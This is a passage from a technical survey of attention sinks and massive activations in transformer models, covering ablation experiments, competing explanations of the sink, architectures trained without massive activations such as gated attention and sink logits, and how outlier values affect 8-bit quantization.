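Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the massive activation causes the sinks by preventing it from forming in Llama-3-8B. In the first layer, they let the attention block update the BOS token as usual but discarded the output of the feed-forward block at that token:

$$x_{\text{BOS}} \leftarrow x_{\text{BOS}} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{BOS}}).$$

The intervention changed nothing at the other tokens. Normally the BOS vector becomes at least a hundred times longer than the others, but after the intervention its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs. The sink rate at the BOS token, which had been between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0 and stayed there in all later layers. The intervention also prevented the activations from collapsing towards a single direction (a later section explains this collapse).

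This is strong evidence for a causal link in that model, because one change at one token removed the sinks everywhere. It doesn't isolate the massive values as the cause, though, because discarding the whole feed-forward output removes more than those few values. The result also doesn't hold in every model. In models that build up their massive activations in stages, removing one stage had only a partial effect on the collapse. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention cases where the sinks survived even though the collapse did not occur. Across their models, changes in the length of the BOS vector from layer to layer had an average correlation of only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. The average is this low partly because the BOS vector in Llama-3-8B itself is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

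## What massive activations and attention sinks do for the model

Massive activations provide a constant that the model needs, and attention heads read this constant through the sinks. Researchers agree less on its purpose. The sink seems to let some heads add nothing to the residual stream, while other heads use it to add the same vector to every token. Both cases look the same in an attention map, so telling them apart also requires examining the value vectors.

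### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues (February 2024) tested whether massive activations matter by replacing them with fixed numbers in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They replaced the values at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as normal. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

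| | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four activations to zero breaks the 7B model. Three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would average about 40%. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,000. An infinite perplexity is worse, and means that either the model gave some correct tokens practically no probability or the computation overflowed.

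As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. This control is fairly weak, because zeroing such small numbers hardly changes them. Replacing the massive activations with their means is a better comparison, because it typically shifts the largest value in the 7B model by around 100 and still does not hurt performance.

The two interventions remove different things. Any activation $a$ is the sum of its mean over many texts and its deviation from that mean on the current text:

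$$a = \bar a + (a - \bar a).$$

Zeroing an activation removes both its mean and its deviation from the mean, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. If zeroing badly damages performance and mean replacement does not harm it, the model needs the constant mean but makes little use of the variation. Researchers who only zero components could mistake one that supplies a constant for one that processes the text, while those who only use mean replacement could conclude that the same component does nothing.

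Normalization affects both results. RMSNorm would have removed most of the variation in the large values anyway, since the two at a token tend to rise and fall together. Zeroing them removes the constant, but it also makes the token's other coordinates much larger than usual when they reach the next block, by a factor of about 155 in the earlier worked example. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the missing constant.

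### Five accounts of the sink

These experiments show that the model needs a constant, but not why. Most explanations concern attention, where the tokens that carry massive activations become sinks. For a head with a single sink token $s$, the output at token $i$ splits into two terms:

$$o_i = A_{i,s}\,v_s + \sum_{j \ne s} A_{i,j}\,v_j.$$

The accounts differ mainly in their assumptions about the first term, so they predict different norms for the sink's value vector $v_s$.

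Sun and colleagues (February 2024) regard the first term as an implicit bias, like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $Wx + b$. They split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are the first word and the first period. The sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every token and very similar for other prompts. They suggest that the model stores the bias at the first token because every later token can attend to it, and at delimiters because these carry little meaning that could be lost. If so, $v_s$ must be constant and its length clearly above zero, since a bias close to zero would have no effect.

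The do-nothing account instead predicts a value vector close to zero. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) studied BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. They found a head that often put nearly all its attention on the separator token and punctuation. These tokens had small value vectors, so the head left the residual stream almost unchanged. On other inputs, the head gave some weight to ordinary tokens and updated the residual stream for only part of the text.

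Bondarenko and colleagues also use this account to explain why the outliers grow so large. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a head can bring the weights on ordinary tokens close to zero only by giving the sink a much higher score. Among 64 tokens, the sink's score must be about 8.7 higher than the others to get 99% of the attention, if the others have equal scores. Because normalization limits the input to the attention block, an earlier feed-forward block has to write a very large value to produce this gap. Training keeps increasing that value because the weights on ordinary tokens never reach zero.

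To test this, they trained BERT with a modified softmax that can output exact zeros. The largest values in the attention outputs fell from about 735 to 20. With a version that could output exact ones but not exact zeros, they stayed high, at 741, which fits the explanation well.

Decoder-only language models show the same pattern in their value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is far longer. The same approximation used for the key gives a value of about $55.1\,u_1 - 32.5\,u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the rows of the value matrix for the two spike coordinates. A head can make this sum small, with little effect on other tokens, by learning rows that are small or that nearly cancel when weighted this way.

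A training experiment gives more direct support. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured the length of the first token's value vector relative to those of later tokens. The ratio was 0.42 in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.36 in one with 350 million. Wang then trained models whose softmax included an extra entry with a learned score and a value fixed at zero, so a head could put attention weight there without adding anything to its output. The ratio rose to 0.99 and 1.01. Apparently, the first token's value did not need to be small once heads had another way to output nothing. Even so, 0.42 is not very close to zero. It is an average over heads and layers, so it could combine heads with near-zero sink values and heads with ordinary ones.

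### Sinks as a brake on mixing

An attention head that does nothing can still be useful to the model. Every attention block mixes information between tokens, and after many layers their vectors can become too similar to be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks slow this down. They derive a bound on how much a small change in input token $i$ can affect the output at token $j$. Apart from a constant for each layer, the bound multiplies the attention weights along each path from $i$ to $j$ and sums the products over all paths. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token has only 20% left to pass on changes in the other tokens. The first token can't pass on those changes either, because it attends only to itself.

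In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the BOS token. Their theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion. Small models they trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common with longer training texts.

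If $v_s$ is constant, it passes on no changes in other tokens, whatever its length, so the bound doesn't require it to be short. But Barbero and colleagues expect it to be short, because they think heads limit mixing by doing nothing. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The over-mixing account describes a benefit to the whole model, while the do-nothing account describes what a single head does, so the two are compatible.

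The evidence that models need sinks to limit how much attention mixes information between tokens is weaker. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with about 120 million parameters whose input always began with the BOS token. Removing the token after training cut the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. However, the model had seen BOS in every training example, so removing it could have raised the loss for other reasons.

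In their other models, sinks and performance do not seem closely linked, at least at this size. In one model trained with a BOS token before each document, removing the token lowered the sink rate from 83.33% to 50.24% but raised the loss only from 2.67 to 2.68. Another model reached the same loss of 2.67 with a sink rate of only 28.23%.

### Sinks as a source or a reference point

A sink could also collect information and broadcast it to many tokens. This idea comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch attend to every other. Broadcasting requires the sink's value vector to have ordinary length, because a very short one would add almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it.

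In a decoder-only language model, the first token can't collect information about the rest of the text because it can attend only to itself. It can broadcast at most its own identity, and normalization removes most of that once massive activations are present, so its broadcast acts much like an implicit bias. A period token later in the text can collect information from the tokens before it, but in LLaMA2-7B its normalized vector is also nearly identical to the first token's.

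In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose that sinks give the model a fixed reference point for locating tokens, like the origin of a coordinate system. They distinguish models with one dominant sink, such as Llama 3.1, from models with several weaker sinks, such as Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, and from BERT-like models with sinks at both ends of the text. They attribute these differences to how each model encodes position.

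Ruscio and colleagues' theory predicts that the sink's key is short but well aligned with the queries, and makes no clear prediction about its value vector. They argue that a short key prevents the sink from dominating the output. But the key affects the output only through the attention weight, and the sink's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. If tokens orient themselves by the vector they receive from the sink, as the equations suggest, that vector's length should be clearly above zero. The sinks in language models have short value vectors, which is some evidence against this version of the theory.

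Part of their argument about position also seems mistaken. Rotary position embeddings leave the first token unrotated, and Ruscio and colleagues say that this gives it a special status. The attention score, however, depends only on the distance between two tokens:

$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q \cdot R_{j-i}\,k.$$

Here $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. Numbering the positions from 5 instead of 0 wouldn't change any of the scores. Li and colleagues turned position 10 of LLaMA2-7B into a sink, which also suggests that the unrotated position isn't essential.

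### Telling silent heads from broadcasting heads

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, developed tests for the do-nothing and broadcast accounts. Suppose that every query in a group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, that the head's output is never longer than $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. They prove that

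$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink gets 90% of a head's attention and the head's output is at most 5% as long as the longest value vector, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ is at most 17% as long as the longest one. A head that produces almost no output by attending strongly to a sink must therefore have a short value vector at the sink.

A broadcasting head has a longer value vector at the sink token and gives every token nearly the same update. The matrix of updates, with one row per token, therefore has a rank of about one, meaning that its rows nearly all lie along a single direction. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

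They first checked these signs on small models, each trained for one task. In the do-nothing task, the head had to leave some tokens unchanged and change others. Tokens to be left unchanged gave the sink 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary value vectors. Setting it to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500.

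In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one token and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. When Fesser and colleagues replaced that token's value in the second layer with one from another example, all tokens received the other example's content instead. The resulting change had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the expected change.

Combining these tests with the zero and mean interventions separates three cases:

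| What the sink does | Length of $v_s$ | Effect of setting $v_s$ to zero | Effect of setting $v_s$ to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the head do nothing | Near zero | Small | Small |
| Adds a constant bias | Clearly above zero | Large | Small |
| Broadcasts information about the input | Clearly above zero | Large | Large |

In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer from Meta, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about one. They report both kinds in other vision transformers too. They analyzed pretrained models including DINOv2-L and OpenCLIP-L and trained their own large vision transformers, but didn't test language models.

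They then changed the sink values and measured the effect on the final patch vectors. For sinks with short values, the choice between zero, the head's average sink value, and a sink value from another image made little difference. For sinks with longer values, zero had a large effect, as expected, but the average or a sink value from another image changed the output much less than an ordinary value did. So most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image, which puts them closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

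An earlier experiment with registers is consistent with this. Registers are extra learned tokens in some vision transformers, and the researchers who introduced them thought they gathered information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues (February 2024) replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller ones.

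The evidence for language models is less complete. Gu and colleagues and Wang measured short value vectors, which support the first row, while the nearly identical updates in LLaMA2-7B support the second. Each row may be right about different heads, as in DINOv2-G.

### How to read an attention map that contains a sink

An attention map shows the weights $A_{i,j}$, with a row for each query and a column for each token it can attend to. A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, a sink must also carry little information. The map can't show whether it does, because the weights don't indicate what the head receives from each token.

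A better measure multiplies each weight by the length of what it delivers, an idea that Wang credits to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020). After the output matrix $W_O$, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ has length

$$c_{i,j} = A_{i,j}\,\lVert W_O^\top v_j \rVert.$$

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink and 10% to a relevant word, whose projected value has length 1. If the sink's projected value has length 0.02, the sink contributes 0.016 and the word contributes 0.10, about six times as much. If the sink's projected value instead has length 1, the attention map is the same, but the sink contributes 0.80, eight times as much as the word.

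This measure is also limited because it gives a high score to a constant bias, which carries no information about the particular text. Subtracting the sink's average contribution over many texts leaves the part that depends on the current text. Contributions can also cancel, so a token with a large $c_{i,j}$ may have little effect on the head's total output.

Some common ways of dealing with the stripe can mislead, such as deleting the sink's column and rescaling each row to sum to one. In a head that gives the sink 98% of its attention, this multiplies the remaining weights by 50, so a token with 1% of the attention appears to have half of it. Hiding the column and leaving the other weights unchanged is safer.

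Blocking attention to the sink inside the model causes the same rescaling, which moves the attention weight to tokens with ordinary values. In the do-nothing task, this raised the error from 0.019 to 0.144, although the sink itself contributed almost nothing. A large effect from blocking therefore doesn't show that the sink carried information.

Averages over many texts can hide what a head does. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B would look like a pure sink head on text without apostrophes. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the sink rate could roughly measure how active a layer is. This works only if the sink's value vectors have small norms, since a head that adds a large bias through the sink is still active.

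### Does weakening the sink improve the model?

Shi and colleagues claim that moderately weakening sinks improves a model, while removing them completely harms it. In the attention blocks that follow the massive activation, they set a share of the first token's input coordinates, called the mask rate, to zero, starting with those that have the largest RMSNorm gains. They applied this to Qwen3-4B, either after ordinary fine-tuning or throughout it, and averaged accuracy over five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

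| Mask rate | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 64.43% | – |
| 0.1 | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 0.3 | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 0.5 | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 0.7 | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 1.0 | 37.89% | 62.24% |

The improvement in this table is small, at most half a percentage point, and it doesn't appear in every model. When Shi and colleagues added the mask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all five scores fell slightly, and their average went from 64.2% to 63.9%. When the mask was present during fine-tuning, the average was 64.6%. They repeated each evaluation with three random seeds, but this doesn't show how much the scores would vary between fine-tuning runs.

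The mask rate also may not measure the strength of the sink. Masking 70% of the coordinates did not reduce accuracy, so whatever the heads depend on must be in the remaining 30%, which have the smallest gains. These probably include the massive activations, since Peng and colleagues found that the gains in Llama-3.1-8B shrink the largest values. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest activations instead, accuracy on two of the tests fell to 49.24% and 29.10%, close to chance. The partial masks may therefore leave the constant mostly intact. Shi and colleagues' attention maps do show a weaker sink after masking, but the improvement in accuracy could still come from the other coordinates.

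The harm from full masking is much clearer, but masking doesn't isolate the sink's effect either. A zero input gives a zero key and a zero value, so the token's attention score is zero for every query. In several models, most scores between ordinary tokens are negative, so a token with a score of zero could still receive a lot of attention. Performance may drop because the model loses the sink's value or because its attention weights change.

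Fine-tuning the model under the full mask also removed most of the harm, bringing accuracy back to 62.24%. Full masking had mixed effects on mathematics and safety tests, where Shi and colleagues masked only one layer during evaluation. It lowered the score on one mathematics test from 43.00% to 38.33%, but raised the score on a test for needless refusals from 66.22% to 79.78%, the best result at any mask rate.

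Removing an attention sink mainly harms models that have learned to depend on it. Models can perform well without a sink if they are trained with another way for attention heads to do nothing, such as a gate on each head's output.

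## Models trained without massive activations

Language models can predict text well without massive activations. Several groups have trained models from scratch whose largest activations are roughly 10 to 40 times smaller than those of a standard model, with about the same perplexity or better. They did this by giving attention heads another way to add a constant or output nothing, or by changing how the model normalizes its vectors. Their experiments also show that massive activations and attention sinks, which usually occur together in standard models, can be separated.

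### A built-in bias for each head

If massive activations supply a constant bias, a model that already has such a bias should not develop them. Sun and colleagues (February 2024) tested this by giving each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, which every token can attend to alongside the real tokens:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

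The two extra vectors are parameters of the head and don't come from any token. They give the head a constant key, so no earlier block needs to write a huge value into the residual stream.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" describes training three versions of GPT-2: the standard model, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with explicit attention biases, which are a learned key and value added to each attention head. All three performed equally well, but only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth instead.

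The sink token probably made no difference because it passes through the residual stream like any other token. Each head still computes the sink token's key from its normalized vector, and a massive activation is still a convenient way to keep that key constant. The experiment used only a small GPT-2, so larger models may behave differently.

### Changing the normalization

Sun and colleagues (March 2026) worked at a larger scale, training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each and changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio is the same measure as Gu and colleagues' sink rate.

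| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to each block, which rescales the block's output before it enters the residual stream. Ignoring the learned gains, each block can add at most 64 to any coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector. Reaching a value of 520 would require the maximum contribution from about eight blocks.

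The QKNorm variant, which follows the open model Olmo 3, also normalizes each block's output, but on the input side it normalizes only the queries and keys. Sun and colleagues take the drop to 92 as confirmation that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another explanation fits the result equally well. In this variant, the value vectors and feed-forward blocks receive the residual stream without normalization, so a value in the thousands would pass straight into them. In a pre-norm model, RMSNorm prevents this.

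DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the tanh turns 2,557 into 1 and 0.3 into about 0.15. A huge coordinate can't push the others towards zero, as it can with RMSNorm. Huge values also add little, since an input of 10 already gives 0.9999.

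All three designs keep a large share of their sinks, and the DynamicTanh model has more than the standard one. The DynamicTanh model's attention patterns show that it still uses the first token as its sink. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations. This is consistent with the experiment in which Llama-3-8B lost its sinks along with its massive activation, because that model had learned to make sinks with massive activations. A model that can't use them during training learns another method.

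Researchers disagree about whether DynamicTanh hurts performance. It did not in the 7B runs. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens, and their DynamicTanh version converged only at the lowest learning rate they tried, 0.0005. Its final loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model, so its perplexity was about 29% higher. They conclude that models need outliers to rescale their other activations, which keeps training stable.

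The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. The 7B runs used a rate of 0.0003, lower than any rate in the 2B experiment, where the standard model trained at 0.0043. RMSNorm may therefore matter partly because it lets a model train at higher learning rates.

### Changing the feed-forward block

Sun and colleagues (March 2026) trained 7B models with other blocks to test whether massive activations depend on the multiplication in the feed-forward block.

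| Block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with multiplication | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two layers with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention instead of feed-forward | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The two-layer block, which uses the smooth function GELU and no multiplication, produced values almost as large as the standard block did. Large values also appeared with a single linear layer and with no feed-forward blocks, although those models built them up over many layers instead of in one step. The multiplication is therefore an efficient way to create massive activations, but it is not the reason models have them.

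### Large activations with few sinks

Massive activations can also occur with few attention sinks. In another set of 7B runs, Sun and colleagues (March 2026) changed which positions in the text counted towards the training loss. When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470, and perplexity stayed at 10.1.

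The proposed explanation for the drop in sinks is that a model trained only on predictions with a long context has less need to ignore distant text. Predicting the next word often requires only the last few words, and a head can ignore distant text by sending its spare attention to the first token. This doesn't explain the tenfold rise in the largest activation.

Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps a model's weights small, had a similar but weaker effect. The largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. This is consistent with the earlier account of RMSNorm, in which further growth in a value that already dominates its vector barely increases its normalized value.

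### Gated attention

A gate lets a head reduce its output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 designs and got the best results by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the normalized residual stream vector of the current token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The sigmoid $\sigma$ returns numbers between 0 and 1. The models in their main tests have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column below gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

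| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, from the current token | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| The same, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, from the attended token | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

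When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, wherever it attends. It no longer needs a token with a short value vector to attend to, so the model has less need for a constant key, or for a massive activation to produce one. The gates in the best model were mostly closed, with an average of 0.116. A model whose gates couldn't go below 0.5, and so couldn't switch a head off, kept nearly all its attention sinks.

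A static gate multiplies the head's output by the same numbers for every token, so it can't switch the head off for one token and leave it on for the next. The head still has to do this through its attention weights, so it still needs a sink. The gate on the values can shrink what the first token contributes, but it depends on the attended token and not on the token doing the attending. The head therefore keeps its sink, although the largest activation falls to 125. Wang also found that the sink remained in a model with 124 million parameters, where a gate on the values left 7.1% of attention on the first token, compared with 6.0% without a gate.

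Sun and colleagues (March 2026) confirmed the difference between static and input-dependent gates in their 7B models. A gate that depended on the current token's residual stream vector lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202. A static gate lowered them only to 42.2% and 1,922. A gate that used only the token's starting vector, and so varied with the token but not its context, lowered them to 31.1% and 1,966. A gate seems to replace the sink only if it depends on the context as well as the current token.

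Gated models also tolerate tighter limits on their activations. Qiu and colleagues (2026) capped every value in the residual stream during training. The standard 2B model diverged early with a cap of 100 or lower, but the same model with gated attention trained with a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960.

How much gating lowers the maximum activation varies a good deal. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), which tested Pythia-410M and a model with a billion parameters, reports a maximum of 17,536 without a gate and 378 with one. In the 2B model of Qiu and colleagues (2026), gating lowered the maximum only from 6,000 to 2,800. They found that gating reduces massive activations but does not remove outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens. A high maximum in a gated model may therefore come from an outlier dimension.

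### A small test of gating and long contexts

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tried to reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters. They trained each model for 1,500 steps on artificial sequences of 96 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 768 tokens, although the title refers to million-token contexts.

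The gate lowered attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but this attention ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three runs of the ungated model, so Rizwan and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 74.9 to 36.2, but even the higher figure is below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation. The gates averaged 0.686, so they were open most of the time. Gating may have failed to remove the sinks because the models had not trained long enough to learn to close the gates.

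Changing the training task had a much clearer effect. When the loss covered only the final answer instead of every token, attention to the first token fell to 4.9%, and the model answered about as well as before. A head needs somewhere to put unused attention mainly at positions where its output affects the loss, and each sequence now had only one such position.

### The sink logits of gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use the extra softmax entry that Wang tested in small models. Its learned score in head $h$, written $b_h$, is called a sink logit and appears only in the denominator:

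$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{i,m})}.$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the usual attention score. If the scores of all the real tokens are well below $b_h$, the head outputs almost nothing.

In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found that the sink logit receives an average of 48% of attention in layers limited to nearby text and 34% in layers that cover the whole text. The first token receives 0.3% in the nearby-text layers, but still receives 9% to 17% in six of the twelve full-text layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar result from a test of the same mechanism at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. The sink logit replaced the first token as the attention sink in some heads, while other heads still used the first token. MiniMax left the sink logit out of the final design.

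Studies disagree on whether gpt-oss has massive activations. Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that they disappear, and argue that a model with a built-in sink does not need them. Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 at one token in gpt-oss-20b, about 7,200 times the median at that token. They also found that the largest values rise sharply and then stay high through many layers, as in a standard model.

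The two groups may have used different model sizes or different text at the first position. Qiu and colleagues averaged activations over layers, but that shouldn't hide a value of 43,000 that persists through many layers. The direct measurement is stronger evidence, at least for the 20B model.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that a model with sink logits may still use a massive activation at the first token to supply a bias. A sink logit has no value vector, so it can only reduce a head's output. The explicit biases in the GPT-2 experiment included a learned value $v'$, which a head could use to add a constant.

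Wang's measurements fit this idea. In the six layers that still attend to the first token, its value vector is 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as a typical one. Wang takes this to mean that the heads use the token's content, but a nearly constant value vector of this length would also work as a bias. But the idea is incomplete, because gated attention removes most massive activations even though it doesn't supply a constant value either.

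### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers can store their massive activations in registers, the extra learned tokens that Darcet, Oquab and colleagues introduced in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). Registers pass through every layer alongside the image patches but don't represent any part of the image. Training with them gives smoother attention maps.

Sun and colleagues (February 2024) found that in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations appear only in register 3, one of the model's four registers. In the last layer, this register also receives most of the attention from the token that summarises the image. In the ordinary vision transformers they studied, massive activations appear at patches that vary from image to image.

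Sun and colleagues describe registers as equivalent to explicit attention biases. The two have a similar effect on attention, but only registers pass through the residual stream. Registers therefore move massive activations out of the patches but don't eliminate them from the model. This still helps researchers who analyze the patch vectors, for example with sparse autoencoders, as long as they leave the registers out.

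*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers can add registers to already trained models.

### Changing the residual stream

Massive activations persist because the residual stream is a running sum, so some researchers have changed how layers' outputs are combined. In one design, attention residuals, each layer's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs, and the model computes new weights at each layer. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports no significant massive activations with attention residuals or with its own related design. The pre-norm model in the same experiment developed them after layer 7.

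Adding a separate place for storage, by contrast, is apparently not enough to remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a model with two residual streams. Blocks could freely write to and erase from one stream, but could only add to the other, which the model used to make its predictions. Massive activations still appeared, although the protected stream should have made them unnecessary if they were a makeshift way to keep a constant from being overwritten.

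### Which open models use these designs

Some of these designs are now in large open models, but measurements of their activations are still patchy.

| Model | Relevant design | Largest activation | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Gated attention | 38.5 | Qiu and colleagues (2026) |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sink logits | 43,008 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Normalization before and after each block | 696,320 | Chen and colleagues |
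| Kimi K3 | Gated attention, linear attention and attention residuals | No figure in its technical report | – |

Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, is the clearest case of a large model without massive activations. It also has weaker sinks than the other models Qiu and colleagues examined, although one of its coordinates is still consistently larger than the rest. Chen and colleagues also found small maxima, between 122 and 956, in four of Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 models, and three of the four don't meet the criteria for massive activations. Gating could explain these small values, but Chen and colleagues don't claim a cause for the differences between model families. Splitting the feed-forward block into many experts, only a few of which process each token, may also keep activations small. The largest value is 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses this design, and 35,328 in Qwen3-32B, which is similar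 in size but doesn't use it.

Normalizing the output of each block does not always prevent massive activations. Google's Gemma 3 does this, much like the sandwich design that lowered the maximum to 520 in the 7B experiment, yet it has the largest activation of the 24 models in the main survey. One possible reason is that the learned gains can make a block's output large again after normalization. Gemma 3's values also grow gradually with depth, as one would expect if many blocks contribute.

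Longer training may add to the difference, since the 7B models were trained on only 100 billion tokens. In Ling-mini, another open model, the maximum activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, combines more of these changes than any other model in the table. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which has no softmax and keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, and the other 24 use gated attention. In experiments with 2B models by Qiu and colleagues (2026), linear attention alone lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 510. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements, and Chen and colleagues' survey doesn't include the model.

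## Outlier dimensions present at many tokens: causes and content

Outlier dimensions remain even in models with gated attention, so coordinates that are large at most tokens need a separate explanation. The leading explanation is that they result from Adam, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates during training). Adam explains why large values fall on single coordinates better than it explains what those coordinates contain. In several models, these coordinates have a useful function, such as making common words more likely.

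### How one coordinate spoils 8-bit rounding

Engineers ran into outlier dimensions through quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A common method, absmax quantization, scales a set of numbers so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, then rounds each result to an integer:

$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

Multiplying $q_i$ by $\max_j |x_j|/127$ approximately recovers $x_i$. Suppose a token's vector contains the values 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, with or without a fourth value of 60.

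| Original value | Integer without the 60 | Recovered | Integer with the 60 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 0.299 | 1 | 0.47 |
| −0.2 | −51 | −0.201 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | – | – | 127 | 60 |

With the large value present, neighbouring integers represent values 0.47 apart. The first two numbers round to the same value and the third rounds to zero, although the 60 is represented exactly.

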